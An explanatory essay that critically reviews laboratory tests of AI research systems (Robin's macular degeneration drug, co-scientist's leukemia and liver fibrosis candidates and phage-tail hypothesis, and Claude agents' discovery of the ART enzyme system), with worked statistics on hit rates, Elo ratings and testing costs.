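Kosmos's explanation for aging neurons still seems to be untested in the laboratory. Scientists have run laboratory tests on candidates from three other systems: FutureHouse's Robin, Google's co-scientist and a group of about 950 Claude agents at Anthropic. Only Anthropic's agents started from a dataset. Robin starts from the name of a disease and co-scientist from a research goal, and both take their first ideas from published papers. Robin also analyzes the data from the experiments it suggests.

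### Robin and a drug for macular degeneration

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, used the system to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It worked in rounds:

1. Robin read 151 papers and listed ten possible causes of the disease, each with a laboratory test that could screen drugs against it.
2. A model judge compared the ten in pairs, and Robin adopted the winner. This was weak phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that normally engulf and digest worn-out pieces of the eye's light-sensing cells.
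3. Robin read about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might strengthen phagocytosis. Another agent wrote a long report on each.
4. A model judge ranked the 30 in a tournament, based on the scientific rationale, the drug's properties and the methods of the supporting studies.
5. People tested the top five and uploaded the measurements. Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, analyzed them.
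6. Robin used the results to suggest a follow-up experiment and a second list of drugs, and people tested ten of those.

In the first round, phagocytosis increased with the compound Y-27632, which blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin then suggested measuring gene activity in treated cells, and Finch found that the gene ABCA1, which helps cells export fats, had become three times as active. The best drug in the second round was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

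Finch can reach different results from the same data and prompt, so Robin can run it ten times and combine the answers. In the gene experiment, Ghareeb and colleagues combined eight runs and looked for genes that more than half had identified. Combining runs works well against errors that vary from run to run. If each of ten runs had a 20% chance of making a particular error, independently of the others, the chance that most of them made it would be 0.6%. But the runs share a model, a prompt and a dataset, so they can all make the same error.

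Ripasudil's estimated effect depended heavily on the analysis. Finch found 7.5 times as much phagocytosis in treated cells as in cells that received only the solvent, while a human analysis found 1.75 times as much. Both found an increase, but its size would matter a great deal to a scientist deciding whether to pay for a larger study. Part of the difference may come from gating, the step in which an analyst decides which readings count as single living cells. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that gating choices vary between people and that Finch relies heavily on prompts written by experts.

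The abstract's description of ripasudil as a "novel treatment" also goes well beyond what the experiment tested. Robin had suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used fluorescent beads because they were available. The result shows that ripasudil makes these cells take up more beads over three hours. It does not show whether the drug helps them clear real debris, and finding out whether it slows sight loss would take animal studies and a clinical trial.

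The idea was only partly new. One of the papers Robin had found already showed that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in donated human cells that were bad at it, and other researchers had suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease. Robin's contribution was to connect these findings to the dry form and then pick a ROCK blocker already used as an eye drop. This was useful because an approved eye drug can reach a trial much faster.

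### Co-scientist's tournament

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026) describes Google's system. A scientist enters a research goal. One agent proposes hypotheses, another reviews them using web searches, and a third ranks them in a tournament. A fourth agent rewrites the leading hypotheses, and the rewritten versions join the tournament.

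The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players invented to rank people who haven't all played each other. A model judge compares two hypotheses, often by simulating a debate between scientists, and names a winner. In the standard version of Elo, the expected score of A against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

and each rating then changes by

K × (result − expected score)

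where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. Suppose A has a rating of 1,300, B has 1,200 and K is 32. A's expected score is 0.64, so A gains 11.5 points by winning, while B would gain 20.5 by causing an upset. The formula is the Bradley–Terry formula from the reward models above, on a different scale.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose steadily as the system ran. This shows that the judge preferred the later hypotheses, but not that they were better. Gemini models both wrote and judged the hypotheses, and the rewriting agents received feedback from earlier debates, so the hypotheses could have become more likely to win debates without becoming more likely to be true. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the ratings aren't based on an independent ground truth.

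They also asked experts to rank the output of four systems on 11 research goals. Co-scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected for every system if the experts had ranked at random.

A similarity graph keeps the tournament from filling up with versions of one idea. While the other agents work, a "proximity" agent calculates how similar the hypotheses are, and the system uses the resulting graph to group them, remove duplicates and explore the range of ideas. In principle, co-scientist's removal of duplicates during the run is better than AutoDiscovery's approach, which merges them only after the budget has run out. The grouping still has the difficulties with similarity thresholds described earlier.

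### Leukemia drugs

For the largest laboratory test, Gottweis and colleagues gave co-scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or about 78,000 possible pairs. They then concentrated on acute myeloid leukemia. Oncologists chose five drugs from 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of the five reduced the survival of leukemia cells in the laboratory.

These candidates already had some evidence behind them. The strongest, binimetinib, is an approved melanoma drug that halved the growth of most of the leukemia cell lines at a concentration of only 2 nanomolar (nM). But an earlier trial had found that it did little on its own for patients with RAS-mutated leukemia that had returned or resisted treatment. Co-scientist first proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis, it proposed frail patients who had already had many treatments, a group similar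 to the one in the earlier trial. The cell experiments can't settle which proposal is better, because a drug that works very well in cells may still do little for patients, as it did in that trial.

In a second test, the team asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia. Experts picked the top three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. The table gives the concentration that halved growth in each cell line, so a lower number means a stronger effect:

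| Cell line | Kind of cell | KIRA6 concentration (nM) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KG-1a | Leukemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Control, not leukemia | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold gap in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the control cells, which is promising for that cell line. But the control cells were about five times as sensitive as HL-60 and ten times as sensitive as MOLM-13, so for leukemias like those two, a useful dose would probably harm healthy cells first. The evidence against the other two drugs comes from MOLM-13, the line on which KIRA6 also did worst. KIRA6 might also have looked like a failure if the team had judged it on MOLM-13 alone.

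The team also tested seven drug combinations for synergy, meaning that the drugs do more together than their separate effects would predict. Five were synergistic in MOLM-13 cells and three in KG-1a cells, but only two in both.

The third project concerned liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Co-scientist suggested proteins that control gene activity as drug targets. Experts selected the three top-ranked targets, and the team tested drugs against them on organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, already has US approval as a cancer treatment.

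### Had earlier papers already given the answer?

Co-scientist's best-known result is a hypothesis that scientists had already confirmed. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI builds its own protein shell but needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to enter a new cell. The puzzle was how the same cf-PICIs had reached so many different species. The team had found, but not yet published, that cf-PICIs use tails from different phages, each suited to different hosts.

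Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that within two days of Penadés describing the problem to co-scientist, it returned five explanations, the first of which matched the team's own. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether the system had seen the unpublished work, and Google replied that it had not.

Critics objected that much of the answer was already in the material given to co-scientist. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that this material included a 2023 paper by Penadés's own group, whose title already stated that these elements steal phage tails to spread in nature. From there, it isn't a huge step to suppose that taking tails from different phages lets the elements reach different species. Penadés agreed that all the pieces were already in print, but said that they were in separate places and that co-scientist had put them together, which would have saved his team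 years.

Both sides can be right. The objection is a strong one against any claim that the idea came from nowhere, but the idea doesn't seem to have been obvious either, since the group that published the 2023 paper took a long time to see it. Answers also tend to look more obvious once they are known. Researchers could measure how obvious this one was by giving the same question and papers to microbiologists who didn't know the result, or to an ordinary language model, and counting how often the tail explanation was ranked first.

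Comparing two days with most of a decade is less fair, because Penadés's team spent those years both thinking of the explanation and establishing that it was true. Co-scientist produced five explanations, and without the team's experiments nobody would have known that the first was correct.

### What 950 agents found in a protein database

Anthropic formed a molecular biology group in the spring of 2026 and announced the group's first result in September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The accompanying paper, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, is *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The agents received one instruction, to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. These enzymes often help bacteria defend against viruses, and biologists use them as tools.

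Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that agents running on Claude Mythos 5 searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. In each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work alongside it, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

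An agent found the system that Anthropic announced outside the main line of investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, the agent noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Yoon and colleagues argue that noticing the unexpected in this way is the main advantage of using language models here, because an ordinary search program sorts sequences by features chosen in advance and misses oddities that those features don't cover.

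They named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in phages with very large genomes and has three parts: the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for editing genes. In CRISPR, a row of repeats stores the guides that direct a cutting enzyme to its target. ART lacks the cas genes usually found near CRISPR repeats.

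Anthropic's human scientists did the laboratory work and found that cells transcribe the row of repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. The team also looked at data that other researchers had published on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. A quarter of an hour into the infection, up to 8% of all the RNA from the phage came from the repeats. This is good evidence that the repeats do something, since a phage would be unlikely to make so much of a useless product. But the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for. The few known systems with the same features can all cut, copy or paste DNA, which is a reason to study ART but not evidence that it does any of these things.

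### Whether AI made the discovery

Some biologists objected to the statement in Anthropic's announcement that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system. According to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), one widely shared post argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

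Other scientists were more favorable. Zhang Mengran's report in *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) quotes Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, who reviewed the material and called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to discovery in biology. "Contributing" is a weaker claim than Anthropic's. The history of CRISPR supports both sides. Researchers noticed its repeats long before anyone understood their function, and that observation proved important through the experiments that followed.

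A second objection was about priority. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a scientist at the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched his team's work, which they had been sharing with Claude. *Media Monitor* (2026) identifies him as Mario Rodríguez Mestre. He wondered whether Anthropic's group had learned from his conversations. Anthropic denies this, and Mestre has stopped using Claude.

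If Mestre's team found the pattern first but hadn't published it, the agent's literature search could not have revealed that. The agent's finding could still be independent, since two groups often reach the same result separately. The more serious possibility is that the model had learned about the pattern from somebody's conversations. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude recognizing the repeats directly in the DNA, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This is evidence that Claude didn't simply recall a description, but it isn't conclusive, because a transcript can't show everything that influenced where the model looked. A dated record of the model's training data would be better evidence.

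### From thousands of candidates to a few results

These are the funnels for the three systems, as far as the published figures allow:

| Search | Considered | Shortlisted | Tested | Positive result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robin, first round | 30 drugs | Top 5 | 5 | Y-27632, in cells |
| Robin, second round | New list of drugs | 10 | 10 | Ripasudil, in cells |
| Co-scientist, leukemia | 2,300 drugs, 34 cancers | 30, then 5 | 5 | 3, in cells |
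| Co-scientist, leukemia drugs without earlier evidence | Ranked list | 3 | 3 | 1, in cells |
| Co-scientist, drug combinations | Not comparable | 7 | 7 | 2, in both cell lines |
| Co-scientist, liver fibrosis | Ranked list | 3 targets | 3 | 2, in organoids |
| Anthropic's agents | About 200,000 enzyme clusters | 19 reports | ART | Repeats produce RNAs |

Ding and colleagues count co-scientist's laboratory work among the rare cases in which anyone has checked generated ideas against something outside the model, so these results are valuable. But the positive results in the last column mean very different things. For the drugs, a specific prediction about cells was correct, while for ART, a system of unknown function was shown to be active. The outcomes of the other 18 reports will be better evidence of the agents' reliability than the one Anthropic chose to announce.

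Percentages from this table would be even harder to interpret. Three successes out of five is a hit rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. Whether 60% is impressive depends on how often other drugs pass the same test. If 30% of the drugs on the list would reduce the survival of leukemia cells at the doses used, five drugs picked at random would produce at least three hits 16% of the time. If only 5% would, that would happen about 0.1% of the time.

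The success rate also depends on whether targets or individual designs are counted. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded for 14 (93%), but only 22–35% of the individual designs bound. The rate for targets is higher because a target counts as a success if any of its designs binds. If each target had ten designs, each with an independent 25% chance of binding, 94% of targets would have at least one that binds.

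The remedy is to test other candidates alongside the system's, without telling the experimenters which are which. Drugs picked at random from the same list would show how easy the test is to pass. Drugs chosen by experts would show whether the system does better than a laboratory would without it. Candidates that the system ranked low would show whether the tournament picks better candidates. In the leukemia experiments, oncologists chose the five drugs from a list of 30, so some of the credit may belong to them.

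The liver project included a small test that compared co-scientist with a human expert. Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who ran the experiments, chose two drugs from his reading of the literature. According to Google DeepMind, neither helped, while two of co-scientist's three picks did. This is the right kind of comparison, but it involves only five drugs and one expert. If chance had decided which two of the five drugs worked, both would have been among co-scientist's picks 30% of the time. A laboratory would need about 42 candidates in each group to reliably detect a difference between hit rates of 30% and 60%.

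### A growing queue

Few laboratories have the resources to test 84 candidates to evaluate software, and many already have more hypotheses than they can test. *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined a survey of 637 scientists with an analysis of 15 million Gemini conversations. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

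Among the scientists who saved time using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of it verifying the output. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports an average saving of about seven hours a week, a quarter of which would be about an hour and three quarters.

The survey's organizers recruited people through online panels, so the sample may include too many frequent users of AI. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble that they also didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. If most are poor, part of the backlog isn't worth testing, and a larger laboratory wouldn't solve the problem.

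Google DeepMind mainly proposes expanding laboratory capacity. It wants governments to open public research facilities to scientists who need to test computational predictions, and to invest in automated laboratories. It is also funding independent scientists to test hypotheses from AI agents. More capacity would help, but cells still take time to grow. Hall quotes James Zou of Stanford, who says that automated laboratories can so far do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

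Codreanu suggests scoring each hypothesis on its feasibility, novelty and expected value, which can conflict. Suppose one hypothesis has a 60% chance of being true, would be worth 10 units if true, and takes a week to test. Another has a 10% chance, would be worth 200 units and takes ten weeks. The first has an expected value of 6 units per week of laboratory time and the second has 2, so a laboratory that ranks hypotheses this way will choose the safer experiment, even though the other has more than three times the total expected value. A laboratory that always does this may never get to its most important questions. In the survey, about half of the scientists said that AI already encourages safer projects in their own work.

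Another way to save money is to put a cheap test before the expensive one. The cell experiments on Robin's and co-scientist's drugs play this role, since animal studies and trials cost far more. Suppose 100 hypotheses include 20 true ones, a cheap test costs 1 unit, and a definitive test costs 50 units and is always right:

| Strategy | Total cost | True hypotheses found | Cost for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
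| Definitive test for all 100 | 5,000 | 20 | 250 |
| Cheap test first, passed by 80% of true and 10% of false hypotheses | 1,300 | 16 | 81 |
| Cheap test first, passed by 30% of both | 1,600 | 6 | 267 |

A cheap test that is good at telling true hypotheses from false ones cuts the cost of each finding by two thirds, although it rejects four true hypotheses. If the test can't tell them apart, it is worse than no test, because the laboratory pays for it and then discards most of the true hypotheses at random. Binimetinib's record in leukemia is a reason to ask whether the cell tests can make this distinction.

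Answering that requires tracking what happened to each hypothesis. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) propose that scientists choose the experiments while an AI system keeps a record linking every result to the hypothesis behind it and revises the hypotheses as results come in. They note that the feedback will be sparse, late and noisy. The record would need to include negative results, and Gottweis and colleagues list poor access to these among co-scientist's main limitations.
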